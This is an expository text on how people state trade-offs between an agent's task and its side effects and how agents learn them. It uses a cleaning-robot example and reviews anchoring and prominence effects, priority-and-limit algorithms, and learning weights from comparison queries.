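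Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, tested this on 336 people in six European countries. Participants considered flats with rents from €600 to €1,500 a month, commutes from 5 to 15 kilometres, and shops 100 to 500 metres away. Each person ranked these objectives and then answered trade-off questions in two forms. In one form, they adjusted the most important objective to match a full improvement in each of the others. In the other, they adjusted each of the other objectives to match a full improvement in the least important one. The average weights were:

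| Procedure | Most important | Middle | Least important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important objective as reference | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Least important objective as reference | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Best-worst trade-off method | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.12 |

The ratio of the middle weight to the largest rises by about 30 per cent from the first row to the second, though the differences look small. An increase of that size would take the robot from 5 rooms per object to 6.5 and switch it to the careful policy. Some people's answers changed far more, and one person's middle weight differed by 0.66 between the two forms.

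One participant's answers show how the contradiction arises. This person considered a cut in rent from €1,500 to €1,000 as good as shortening the commute from 15 kilometres to 5, and a cut to €1,200 as good as having the shops 100 metres away instead of 500. Given the participant's value functions, these answers meant that rent had 2.4 times the weight of the commute and 4 times the weight of the shops. The participant also considered shortening the commute from 15 kilometres to 10 as good as having the nearer shops, which gave the commute twice the weight of the shops. The first and third comparisons together imply that rent had 4.8 times the weight of the shops, which contradicts the 4 from the second.

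To test whether such differences affect decisions, Sun and colleagues ranked simulated sets of five flats, none of which was better than another on everything. The rankings from the two forms of the trade-off procedure had an average correlation of 0.69, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order, so they disagreed on about 3 of every 20 pairs of flats.

The best-worst trade-off method uses both forms of the question so that opposite errors can offset each other. In the robot example they cancel exactly, since the geometric mean of 4 and 6.25 is 5. This happens because the owner adjusts by the same fraction in both directions, which real people may not do.

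In the experiment, the method's weights for the most important and middle objectives fell between those from the two forms, and its rankings of the flats were closer to each form's than the two forms' rankings were to each other. Sun and colleagues conclude that the method reduces anchoring, but they calculated all three rows of the table from the same answers, so a compromise between the two forms was almost bound to fall between them. With three objectives, the algebra always gives the least important one the same weight as when it is the reference. Nobody knew the participants' true weights, so the experiment could not show whether the compromise was more accurate.

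The experiment doesn't prove that anchoring was the cause, either. People may also give an objective extra weight because they have to express their answer in its units, an effect researchers call scale compatibility. Either effect would give the adjusted objective more weight. Changing the starting level while keeping the units the same would help separate them, because only anchoring would make the answer follow the starting level.

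### Choosing and matching

The largest discrepancy is between the answers people give when choosing an option and when stating a number. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, described two road-safety programmes for Israel, where about 600 people died in traffic accidents each year. The first would reduce annual deaths to 500 at a cost of $55 million, and the second to 570 at a cost of $12 million. Choosing the first means paying an extra $43 million to save 70 more lives, or about $614,000 a life. When asked to choose, 67 per cent of people picked the more expensive programme.

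In a task called matching, other participants saw the same programmes with one number missing and filled it in to make the two equally attractive. Someone who answers $40 million for the cost of the expensive programme is willing to pay an extra $28 million for the 70 lives, or $400,000 each, and should therefore reject the programme at $55 million. Only 4 per cent of the matching answers favoured the expensive programme.

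Random slips cannot explain this gap. If hardly anyone preferred the expensive programme and everyone chose by tossing a coin, only half would have picked it. Tversky and colleagues concluded that the more important, or more prominent, objective gets greater weight in choice than in matching, a pattern known as the prominence effect.

*The prominence effect in healthcare priority setting* reports a more recent test with 1,348 people, including international experts on health priorities. Participants took the role of policymakers, adjusted treatments until they considered them equally good, and then chose between them. Indifferent people should not systematically favour either treatment, but the general population chose the one with the lower health risk 92 per cent of the time, and the experts did so 84 per cent of the time. This suggests that professional experience with a trade-off offers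 only limited protection against inconsistent answers.

One explanation is that choosing and matching encourage different ways of thinking. People can choose by looking for the option that is better on whatever matters most, which is also easy to justify to others, but matching requires them to work with amounts. According to *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, judgements of how strongly people prefer an option resemble choices in this respect, while equivalents in money resemble matching. Ratings fall between the two. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* proposes instead that people give the prominent objective more weight when their goal is to tell options apart than when it is to make them equal.

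For the cleaning robot, the trade-off procedure is a matching task and picking a policy is a choice task. An owner who treats damage as the prominent concern could sincerely give a rate of 5 rooms per object and still choose the careful policy, as if the rate were above 6. If cleaning were the prominent concern, the same owner might choose the fast policy, as if the rate were below 2.

The prominence effect does not explain every difference between weighting procedures. If matching only reduced the weight of the most important objective, trade-off weights should be more even than swing weights. Fischer found them less even, and Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen found no clear difference. The choice of reference objective may partly explain these results, since people in Sun and colleagues' experiment gave the most important objective more weight when they used it as the reference.

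### Three explanations

The simplest explanation is that people have stable preferences and report them with random error. On this account, the owner is willing to give up 5 rooms per object, and each answer lands somewhere near 5. Repeated answers would then scatter around one value, different procedures would agree on average, and averaging would bring the result closer to the truth. *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error* simulated people whose weights were correct on average but contained random errors. Weights based on numerical ratios led to decisions at least as good as those from weights based only on the order of the objectives. If random error were the only cause of inconsistent answers, designers should keep using numerical answers and collect more of them.

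Random error may well account for much of the disagreement in the internet experiment. The top job changed between procedures for 31 per cent of participants, but they used each procedure only once, so nobody knows how many would also have changed it on repeating the same procedure. But random error cannot explain why changing the reference objective moves average weights in a predictable direction, or why 67 per cent of choices but only 4 per cent of matching answers favoured the same road-safety programme.

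Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen suggest that the numbers people give may reflect only how they rank their objectives. In this account, the owner knows which objective matters most but has no definite view of how much more it matters, so they space the numbers in convenient steps from wherever the procedure starts. Pöyhönen gives the example of someone who scores four objectives 10, 20, 40 and 70 in SMART, then 70, 80, 90 and 100 in swing weighting. The order is the same, but the top objective's weight falls from 0.50 to 0.29.

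A habit like this could easily change the robot's policy. Suppose an owner ranks breakages first, rooms second and blocking third, and always spaces the scores ten points apart. SMART then gives scores of 30, 20 and 10, and an exchange rate of 5 × 30 / 20 = 7.5 rooms per object. Swing weighting gives scores of 100, 90 and 80, and a rate of 5 × 100 / 90 = 5.6. The robot would be careful after the SMART interview and moderate after the swing weighting interview, though the owner gave the same ranking in both.

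The rank-only explanation predicts that people will use the same steps on a scale even when the numbers attached to them change. AHP can test this because its step "strongly more important" stands for 5 on the usual scale but only 2.33 on the alternative "balanced" scale. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen report that people used each step about equally often on both scales, as the explanation predicts.

Their percentages suggest a somewhat weaker conclusion, that participants may have made some allowance for the numbers, but far from enough. People need stronger words to express the same ratio on the balanced scale, and 45 per cent of answers there were stronger than "strongly", compared with 30 per cent on the usual scale. But 86 per cent of answers on the usual scale meant a ratio of at least 3, compared with 45 per cent on the balanced scale.

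The multiples of ten are weaker evidence. Someone who rounds a score of 83 to 80 still gives much more information than a rank of second, and the rounding changes an exchange rate by only about 4 per cent. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen also calculated weights from each person's ranking alone, using a formula that gives three objectives weights of 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11. These weights put the same job first as direct rating, SMART, swing weighting or the trade-off procedure for 76 to 78 per cent of people, while the four procedures agreed with each other for 80 to 86 per cent. The numbers people gave therefore seem to carry some information beyond rank, though a formula with less steep weights might have agreed with the procedures just as often.

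The rank-only account also explains little about the road safety answers, where people filled in dollars or deaths instead of choosing points on a scale. Pöyhönen presents the account as a possible common explanation for several biases, including range insensitivity and splitting bias, but says researchers have yet to test it fully.

The third explanation is that people often construct their preferences while answering. An owner who has never thought about rooms and breakages together has no exchange rate to report, so they work one out from whatever the question makes noticeable. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, argues that when supposedly equivalent questions get systematically different answers, it is hard to say what a preference is, or in what sense it exists. If people do construct their preferences this way, the form of a question should push answers in a particular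 direction, most strongly when the trade-off is unfamiliar. The prominence effect and the effect of the reference objective both fit the first part of this prediction. The results from health experts only modestly support the second part, because the experts' choices were nearly as lopsided as the public's.

People may give contradictory answers like these even when their underlying values are stable. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992), in *A Change-of-Process Theory for Contextual Effects and Preference Reversals*, found that people ranked gambles differently when rating their attractiveness than when stating buying prices. The answers did not fit the theory that weights change with the task. Mellers and colleagues propose instead that people keep the same values for the parts of a gamble but combine them by a different rule depending on the task.

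Preference construction also has limits. A robot owner who is unsure whether an object is worth 4 rooms or 7 can still be certain that it is worth more than 1 and less than 50, and can reject any policy that is worse on every objective. The evidence fits people having firm views about some comparisons, a rough order of priorities, and no settled number for many of the closer trade-offs. The mix probably varies by person and objective.

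### Checking the answers

A consistency check is an extra question whose answer the analyst can predict from earlier answers. For the owner who gave ratios of 1, 2 and 4, the first two answers imply that ending all blockings is worth 10 extra rooms, but the third implies 5. The analyst can show the owner both figures and ask which is closer. This question is easier to think about than a table of ratios, and it shows the owner what difference the contradiction makes.

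Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen gave their participants no such feedback, so their inconsistency scores describe unassisted answers. They recommend asking redundant questions under every procedure and using more than one procedure. Pöyhönen also recommends that the analyst check what happens when an objective is divided and discuss any discrepancy with the person. Pöyhönen considers it an open question whether these methods can ever describe preferences reliably without an analyst's help. This is a serious concern for a robot that asks its questions on a settings screen.

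Consistency checks can also create agreement that means very little. An owner can remove a contradiction by changing whichever answer is easiest to change, or by accepting the figure the software suggests. The revised answers will pass every consistency test, but so did the answers of the 36 people who called everything equal. The software should therefore keep both the original and the revised answers.

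Varying the order of the questions can also help distinguish a settled preference from a constructed one. Designers could have some owners begin by adjusting rooms and others by adjusting breakages, then show both groups the conflict and let them revise. If both groups end up near 5 rooms per object, they probably had a fairly stable preference that the first question distorted. If one group stays near 4 and the other near 6.25, the final figure still depends on where the interview began, and the designers should treat the choice between the moderate and careful policies as one the owners have not yet made. Sun and colleagues left out the revision stage that normally belongs to the best-worst trade-off method, so their experiment cannot show which result would occur.

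## When people set priorities or limits instead of exchange rates

An owner may give exchange rates between 4 and 6.25 rooms per object, depending on the question, yet say without hesitation that they will accept at most two broken objects a month. Other owners rank the objectives, putting either cleaning or safety first. Designers can build an agent that uses such limits or rankings to choose a policy without any weights.

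Strict priority ranks the objectives, and a lower one counts only when the options tie on every higher one. This is called lexicographic priority, because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter and then the second. The robot works carefully if breakages come first, but it works fast if rooms come first, since 60 rooms beats 56 no matter what it breaks.

Slack softens a priority by letting the agent give up a set amount of the first objective, measured from the best level it could reach, to do better on the second. If cleaning rooms comes first and the slack is 4, the robot considers only policies that clean at least 60 − 4 = 56 rooms. The moderate and fast policies both meet this limit, and the robot chooses the moderate one because it breaks less.

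A limit is a level of a side effect that the agent must not exceed, whatever the gain on the task. For example, a cleaning robot discards the policies that exceed the limit and picks, of the remaining policies, the one that cleans the most rooms.

| Rule | Policy selected | Rooms per object that would select the same policy |
|---|---|---|
| Rooms first, no slack | Fast | Below 2 |
| Rooms first, slack of 4 rooms | Moderate | 2 to 6 |
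| Rooms first, slack of 10 rooms | Careful | Above 6 |
| Breakages first, no slack | Careful | Above 6 |
| At most 1 broken object a month | Careful | Above 6 |
| At most 2 broken objects a month | Moderate | 2 to 6 |

### The exchange rate implied by a limit

An owner who sets a limit of one broken object gets the policy that suits someone whose rate is above 6 rooms per object. If the same owner gave a rate of 5 in an interview, the limit conflicts with that rate. A limit of two would have agreed with it. The mistake does little harm here, because at a rate of 5 the careful policy is worth only one room less than the moderate one.

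The implied rate becomes more exact if the robot can change policy from night to night and the limit applies to the average. As the limit rises from 1 object to 2, the robot can then move gradually from 50 rooms to 56, gaining 0.6 rooms for each extra tenth of an object. Any limit between 1 and 2 therefore implies a rate of 6 rooms per object. Between 2 and 4, the robot gains 4 rooms for 2 objects, so the rate is 2. Economists call this rate the shadow price of the limit.

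A shadow price depends on what the agent can do, so it can change even if the owner's opinions stay the same. Suppose engineers develop a policy that cleans 70 rooms and breaks 2 objects. With a limit of one broken object, the robot still cleans 50 rooms, so the owner now gives up 20 rooms to save an object, though nobody asked whether an object is worth that much. The limit also gives no credit for breaking fewer objects than it allows. A policy that cleaned 49 rooms and broke nothing would be rejected in favor of the careful policy, which cleans one more room, although an owner with a rate of 5 would prefer it to any of the original three.

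Limits can also select policies that no constant exchange rate would. The weakened moderate policy, with 52 rooms and 2 breakages, lost to the careful or the fast policy at every exchange rate. A limit of two breakages selects it, and so does putting rooms first with a slack of 8 rooms.

### Algorithms that put the task first

*A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) gives the assigned task priority over avoiding side effects, but lets the agent do worse at the task, within a set limit, to reduce them. The agent doesn't know at the start which side effects it causes. For example, a robot pushing a box across a room might take the shortest route and dirty a rug because nobody thought to include the rug in its model. The agent collects feedback on its actions, trains a model to predict the penalty for each action in each situation,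 and then plans again with minimizing those penalties as its second objective.

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022), a longer version of the work, explains how to calculate the smallest slack that avoids all side effects. The algorithm finds the best way to do the task, removes every action that causes a side effect, and finds the best way again. The slack is how much worse the second way is than the first. If the shortest route takes 20 moves and the shortest one that misses the rug takes 23, the slack is 3 moves. If every route crosses the rug, the calculated slack is infinite and a person has to choose one instead. The cleaning robot's owner would have to do this, since all three policies break something.

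The agent spreads its slack over many actions. If γ is the discount factor, the number slightly below 1 by which each later reward shrinks, and δ is the total slack, then each action may fall short of the best one by at most

(1 − γ) × δ

The experiments used a γ of 0.95, so a total slack of 4 would allow a loss of 0.2 per action.

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the method in simulations of box-pushing and of a car that could splash pedestrians by driving fast through puddles. Severe side effects carried a penalty of 10 and mild ones 5. When the side effects were avoidable, 500 randomly chosen queries about individual actions were enough to reduce the penalties substantially. Demonstrations by a person worked less reliably, because the agent learned nothing about places the demonstrator never visited. Raising the slack from 40 to 100 per cent of the calculated amount tended to reduce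 penalties and hardly changed the cost of the task. The calculated slack was typically no more than 15 per cent of that cost.

The experiment also included an agent that subtracted a weighted penalty from its task reward. It did badly when it had to learn the penalties from feedback, but with perfect knowledge of the side effects it sometimes came close to the best possible result. Errors in the learned penalties therefore explain much of its poor performance, so the comparison is only weak evidence that priorities work better than weights.

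One drawback of slack, which an exchange rate avoids, is that the agent will use up all its slack even for a minimal improvement, as Saisubramanian and colleagues point out. Suppose the careful policy broke 1.9 objects a month instead of 1. With a slack of 10 rooms, the robot would still choose it over the moderate policy, giving up 6 rooms to save a tenth of an object, or 60 rooms per object.

The other drawback is that slack is measured from the best policy available. If the robot acquired a reckless policy that cleaned 70 rooms and broke 9 objects, a slack of 4 rooms would rule out every policy that cleaned fewer than 66, leaving only the reckless one. An owner who had been getting 2 breakages a month would get 9 because the robot could now work faster. The owner could prevent this by asking for at least 56 rooms instead of allowing a loss of 4.

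Putting the task first also makes the method unsuitable for safety-critical side effects, according to Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar's survey, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*. They have in mind harms like a dirty rug, which a user might well accept if keeping it clean made the job take ten times as long.

### Algorithms that put safety first

In 2021, Vamplew and colleagues reversed the order in a design for agents that should disturb their surroundings as little as possible. Their agent treats all side effect levels within a threshold as equally good, and compares options on the task only when they tie on the side effect. This resembles a limit, but differs when no option meets the threshold. A limit of zero breakages would leave the cleaning robot with no permitted policy, while a threshold of zero would let it fall back on the careful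 policy, which comes closest to zero.

In four small grid worlds, the agent eventually learned the best behaviour. In one of them, it had to deliver bottles without leaving any broken ones behind. During training there, it sometimes stopped doing anything useful because its random exploration made every way of finishing the job look too likely to breach the threshold. This lasted until it explored less.

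*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) gives a general definition that covers either order. Of all policies, it keeps those whose expected total on the first objective is within a tolerance ε₁ of the best. Of those, it keeps the ones within ε₂ of the best on the second objective, and so on down the list. A tolerance of zero gives strict priority. The paper proves that its algorithms converge to such policies under certain conditions, although the agent may behave unsafely while it is still learning.

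Their safety experiments put avoiding harm first and the task second. They ran each algorithm ten times in three simulated environments and compared the results with those of algorithms that work under limits.

- On a moving cart with a pole to balance, most of the algorithms learned to stay in the safe region. Two of the three priority-based ones avoided danger more aggressively than the rest and earned less on the task.
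- In a grid with unsafe squares, one priority-based algorithm was the safest of all but never earned any reward. The other two were about as safe as the best of the remaining algorithms and earned the most.
- At a busy road junction, every algorithm caused about as many collisions as an agent that acted at random. The priority-based ones still got better at reaching their destination.

Skalse and colleagues describe the junction result as a graceful failure, because the agents moved on to the second objective when the first proved too hard. For a real car, this would be a poor outcome, because an agent that can't reduce its collisions shouldn't be improving its journey times. A limit on collisions would set a minimum standard for rejecting such an agent, which a ranking of objectives lacks.

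Giving safety priority has an advantage over setting a limit when nobody knows what level of safety is possible, as Skalse and colleagues also note. An owner who has never had a cleaning robot can't tell whether one breakage a month is good or bad, and may set a limit that is far too loose or impossible to meet. An owner who asks for as few breakages as possible doesn't have to guess at a limit.

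### Penalties that grow with the harm

Functions that penalise bad levels more and more heavily fall between a constant exchange rate and a limit. For instance, a robot could score each policy by the number of rooms minus the square of the number of breakages. The first broken object then cancels out 1 room, the second 3, the third 5 and the fourth 7. The careful policy scores 50 − 1 = 49, the moderate one 56 − 4 = 52 and the fast one 60 − 16 = 44.

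A steeper penalty curve behaves more like a limit. If the penalty is 0.2 times the cube of the number of breakages, the weakened moderate policy scores 52 − 1.6 = 50.4, compared with 49.8 for the careful policy and 47.2 for the fast one. The curve therefore selects a policy that no constant rate could. A fourth breakage is still allowed, but it is worthwhile only if it brings a large gain.

These curves still belong to the additive value function, which scores each objective separately, as long as the agent adds the scores. One example, SFELLA, scores a positive level x as ln(x + 1) and a negative level as 1 − e^(−x), then adds the scores for all objectives without giving any of them priority. A gain of 4 scores about 1.6 and a loss of 1 scores about −1.7, so the gain does not make up for the loss.

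The result depends heavily on the units. If the same gain and loss are measured in tens, they become 0.4 and 0.1 and score 0.34 and −0.11, so the gain now easily outweighs the loss. Choosing the units is therefore a way of setting the exchange rate, and designers may do this without noticing.

SFELLA's designers compared it with the threshold method in the same four grid worlds, multiplying the rewards by factors from 0.01 to 100. When they rescaled the side-effect rewards, SFELLA made fewer serious mistakes during learning in 5 of 16 cases and more in 2. Its clearest advantage was in the breakable bottles world, where it avoided stalling because it always gave some weight to progress on the task. The threshold method did better in a world where the agent had to move a box without trapping it in a corner. By the end of training, the two methods performed equally well in three of the four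 worlds, so the choice between them mainly affected mistakes made during training.

All of these experiments used small simulated worlds, and their designers chose the slack, thresholds and curves. The results show that agents can follow such rules, but not whether people can state rules they will be happy with.

More recent work gives up maximising altogether. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that only has to achieve a result within a set the user has defined as acceptable. The paper's example is an order for 10 pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, at no more than €1 each. The agent never combines the measures into one score, and when there are several ways to meet the request, it can choose more cautious actions.

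For the robot, the set of acceptable outcomes might be at least 50 rooms and at most 2 breakages, which includes both the careful and the moderate policies. The boundary can also slope. For example, an owner could accept any outcome where rooms minus 5 times breakages is at least 45, which includes the same two policies and excludes the fast one. The exchange rate then defines what is good enough, and the robot has no reason to maximize the score.

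The algorithm starts from a set of reference policies, one more than the number of measures, and at each step mixes actions so that the expected totals stay inside the acceptable set. Dima and colleagues prove that this works if the agent knows the probabilities of its actions' outcomes, the world is finite and no situation recurs. The guarantee covers only averages, so an occasional month could still have 4 breakages. An owner who minds this can instead limit the probability of exceeding 2 breakages, and one of the algorithms that Skalse and colleagues used for comparison works with this type of limit.

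### Why people might prefer a limit

A limit in natural units avoids several of the errors that distort weights. "Two broken objects a month" means the same thing whether the worst policy on the list breaks 4 objects or 12, and rescaling the rewards does not change it. A limit also protects against mistakes in the weights. An owner who fails to adjust the weights for the wider range ends up with the fast policy, but with a limit of two broken objects a month, the same weights select the moderate one.

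Splitting an objective can still cause problems when people set limits. If the designers replace a limit of one broken object with a limit of one for staff belongings and another of one for office equipment, they double the number of breakages allowed. A longer list of side effects therefore makes the robot too lax unless someone also caps the total, whereas with weights it tends to make the robot too cautious when owners weigh all the items at once.

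Some people also object to being asked for a rate at all. The psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca studied "protected values", which people say they would not trade for anything else, especially money. In their experiments, people who refused a trade-off also tended to say that the amount of harm made no difference, feel a moral obligation, and get angry that a trade was suggested. Someone who thinks the amount makes no difference cannot sensibly answer a swing-weighting question, which is entirely about amounts.

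Philip Tetlock, another psychologist, uses the term taboo trade-off for an exchange between something people hold sacred, such as a life, and something ordinary, such as money. In one experiment, participants read about a hospital administrator deciding whether to pay for an operation to save a child. They thought worse of an administrator who took a long time to decide, even one who chose to pay. An owner may similarly object to a robot calculating how many clean rooms are worth an injured visitor, even if it always decides in the visitor's favour. If so, putting more weight on injuries would not remove the objection.

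Protected values often concern acts more than outcomes. An owner might tolerate accidents but insist that the robot never deliberately push someone's belongings off a desk to clean faster. That owner needs a rule prohibiting the act, because a cap on monthly breakages would still let the robot push things off desks until it reached the cap.

### Where refusals and strict priorities break down

Strict priority allows a tiny risk to outweigh any benefit. Suppose the careful policy cleans 50 rooms and breaks one object a month, while a new policy cleans 60 rooms and breaks 1.001 objects, or one more object every 83 years. If breakages come first, the robot has to reject the new policy, giving up 10,000 rooms for each object saved. A firm limit of one breakage a month also excludes it. Almost everything a robot does carries some small risk, so under strict priority the second objective would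 hardly ever affect the choice. In practice, the robot could end up like the agent that was safest in the grid world and earned nothing.

Slack or a tolerance solves this problem by letting the agent ignore small differences. But someone has to decide how small, which again means deciding how much harm to accept for how much benefit.

People who refuse to trade may also be trading without realising it. An owner who says that no amount of cleaning justifies a broken object can leave the robot switched off, with no clean rooms and no breakages. By running the careful policy instead, the owner accepts one broken object in exchange for 50 clean rooms. If the owner has a constant rate, this choice puts it below 50 rooms per broken object, and preferring the careful policy to the moderate one puts it above 6, despite the owner's refusal to name a rate.

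In later experiments, Baron and Sarah Leshner found that many people withdrew an absolute refusal after thinking about counterexamples, and that people were more willing to trade when the harm was small and unlikely compared with the benefit. People who refuse may have a very high exchange rate, or may reasonably suspect that whoever proposes the trade stands to gain from it. Their refusals are still informative, but designers should not build a rule with no exceptions based on one sentence in an interview.

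A follow-up question can help designers tell whether an owner really wants a limit. They could ask whether the owner would accept one extra broken object in 83 years in exchange for 10 more clean rooms every night. Owners who accept were probably using the limit as a convenient round number, and the designers can then look for the exchange rate behind it. Owners who still refuse may really want the limit, and the designers should show them how many clean rooms they would give up to keep it.

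### What 183 users said they would tolerate

Few people seem to reject ordinary side effects outright. *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, 2021) reports a survey about a robot vacuum cleaner that sprays water on the wall and a self-driving car that bumps through potholes or brakes sharply at stop signs. The researchers recruited 500 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and invited 300 of them to answer questions about both machines. They received 183 valid responses for each machine.

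Participants rated their tolerance for side effects as low, medium or high, and the ratings varied by person and by the severity of the effect. People were willing to put up with mild to moderate effects but wanted as few of them as possible. They were generally willing to accept somewhat worse performance, such as a longer route, to avoid side effects. They were more willing to do this for the car than for the vacuum cleaner, which Saisubramanian suggests is because human drivers also take detours to avoid bumpy roads.

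These answers fit priority with slack, since people accepted a bounded loss on the task, but they fit an ordinary exchange rate equally well. Someone who tolerates a few bumps and would accept a slightly longer drive to avoid them is trading one for the other, and three levels of tolerance are too coarse to measure the rate. The participants also only imagined the machines, and none of the side effects threatened anyone's safety, so the survey provides little evidence about how people would react to serious harm.

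Participants were also willing to help the machines by giving feedback, marking out safe areas or rearranging their surroundings. Moving a vase off the floor, for example, gives the machine better options, which can help more than a precise weight on side effects. In the 2022 paper, Saisubramanian and colleagues developed an algorithm to recommend the change to the room that most reduces the penalty for side effects, after subtracting the effort of making the change. The calculation needs both amounts in the same units, so the person still has to say how much effort it is worth to avoid a side effect such as a dirty rug.

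### Rules for a general-purpose model

Rules written for AI models also combine priorities, limits and judgement. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave, and its overview includes the aims of empowering users and preventing serious harm. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says that an agent with incomplete instructions should fill in the details itself while "carefully controlling real-world side effects". This wording favours limiting side effects but doesn't specify how much of the task the agent should sacrifice to do so.

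OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it gives as a reason that models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not cover. The new version is organised around five values, including minimising harm. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. The boundaries work like limits, but consequences that fall short of a boundary still have to be weighed against the task.

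The document also contains a chain of command, a strict priority among people that determines whose instructions apply when those of OpenAI, developers and users conflict. It could settle whether a user may tell an agent to work faster and risk more damage. If no one has given an instruction about damage, the agent has to infer from the context how much the user would accept.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He mainly objects that many of the new examples have answers that several considerations already support, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. For side effects, the difficult cases are those where a modest harm must be weighed against a substantial benefit. A worked example of such a case would show roughly what exchange rate OpenAI has in mind, just as the robot owner's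 choice of policy shows the owner's.

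## How agents learn exchange rates from comparisons of behaviour

An owner who picks the moderate policy reveals an exchange rate between 2 and 6 rooms per object without having to name one. An agent can narrow that range by collecting more choices. Its usual tool is the comparison query, a question that shows two behaviours or outcomes and asks which is better. The agent repeats five steps:

1. It shows the owner two behaviours, such as summaries of two months' work.
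2. It records which one the owner prefers.
3. It updates its beliefs about the weights.
4. It chooses the comparison query whose answer should teach it most.
5. It adjusts its policy to its new beliefs.

The third step needs a rule that connects exchange rates with choices.

### From a choice to a belief

If owners never made mistakes, choosing the careful policy over the fast one would prove that the rate is above 3.33 rooms per object, since 50 − k is greater than 60 − 4k only above that point. Real answers vary, so most systems use the logistic choice model, also called the Bradley–Terry model. It gives the probability that a person chooses option A over option B as

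P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V_A − V_B)))

where V_A and V_B are the values of the options to that person. The consistency parameter, β, sets how strongly the choice depends on the difference in value. If β is 0, the person might as well toss a coin, and if it is very large, the person almost always picks the better option. With values measured in rooms and a β of 0.2 per room, an owner picks an option that is better by 1 room 55 per cent of the time, by 5 rooms 73 per cent of the time, and by 10 rooms 88 per cent of the time.

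Suppose the robot's designers think the owner's rate is either 5 rooms per object or 1.67, the rate implied by weights that ignored the clumsy policy's wider range. They consider both equally likely. At a rate of 5, the careful policy is worth 45 rooms and the fast one 40, so the owner would choose the careful policy with probability 0.73. At a rate of 1.67, the careful policy is worth 48.3 rooms and the fast one 53.3, so that probability is 0.27.

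The owner chooses careful. Bayes' rule multiplies the earlier probability of each rate by the probability of this answer at that rate, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. The new probability that the rate is 5 is

0.5 × 0.73 / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.73

If the owner chooses careful again, the probability rises to 0.88. If the owner chooses fast instead, it returns to 0.50.

The robot can adjust its policy using the average of the two rates, weighted by their probabilities. The average was 3.33 before the first answer and is 4.1 after it, and the moderate policy is best at both values. The owner would have had to choose fast over careful three times in a row to bring the average below 2 and switch the robot to the fast policy.

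How fast the agent learns depends on β. If the designers had assumed a β of 1 per room, the first answer alone would have raised the probability from 0.50 to 0.99, even if it had been a careless click. The model also treats all errors as random, so it does not account for biases that push answers in one direction.

### Choosing the next comparison

The robot learns much more from some comparison queries than from others. One way to rank queries is by information gain, which is how much an answer should reduce the robot's uncertainty on average. If the robot considers two exchange rates equally likely, and no others possible, it has 1 bit of uncertainty.

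| Comparison query | Chance of the first option at 5 rooms per object | Chance at 1.67 | Information gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful or fast | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Moderate or fast | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| Moderate or careful | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.02 |

Asking the owner to compare the careful and fast behaviours is the most informative query, because the two possible exchange rates predict opposite answers. Comparing moderate with careful is less useful, since an owner would probably choose moderate at either rate. Information gain doesn't measure whether the answer would change the robot's policy, but methods that choose queries by regret take this into account.

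An agent can ask only about behaviours it has available to show, so *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) generates new ones. The system is given the objectives and has to learn their weights. It draws several sets of weights from its current beliefs, works out the best behaviour for each set, and scores every pair of behaviours by information gain. It also searches for changes to the simulated surroundings that would make the next question more informative. On a delivery robot's map, it might turn grass into gravel to see whether the user would still accept a longer route.

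In simulations and a user study, the system learned weights more accurately than earlier methods, and participants reported less mental effort. The researchers assigned preferences to the participants, who used them to answer six queries per task. The study therefore tests how quickly the system can recover a trade-off that people already have in mind. An owner who has never weighed rooms against breakages may not have such a trade-off in mind.

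### Learning trade-offs from people and simulated users

A weighted sum is only one possible form for the owner's values. Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, instead used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every possible outcome an estimated value and a margin of uncertainty. An answer about one outcome also changes the estimates for similar outcomes, while the margin stays wide for outcomes unlike any the owner has been asked about. The system can therefore learn curved value functions, or learn that one objective matters more when another is poor. It next shows the owner the outcome with the largest expected improvement over the best one so far.

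Zintgraf and colleagues took the objectives as given and compared several ways of asking users about them. In pairwise questioning, the user compares the preferred outcome from the last pair with a new one. In ranking, the user inserts each new outcome into a growing ordered list. In clustering, the user picks the best outcome and sorts the rest into a better and a worse group. Unlike Tung and colleagues, they showed only achievable outcomes, because they worried that impossible ones would bias users and raise false hopes.

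Their system can start from the guess that all objectives have equal weight. This guess helped in the first few rounds but hindered the system later, so they dropped it after five queries. The exchange rates that equal weights imply also depend on the range of each objective.

With simulated users and five objectives, ranking and clustering led to better outcomes than pairwise questions. This advantage disappeared in a test with 50 responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants followed a written description of someone else's preferences to choose between job offers that differed in salary, days of working from home and length of probation. In one minute they answered about 15 pairwise questions, or 8 to 10 ranking or clustering questions, and found similarly good jobs with all three methods. Most preferred ranking, but participants more often felt that the system understood them when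 it asked pairwise questions.

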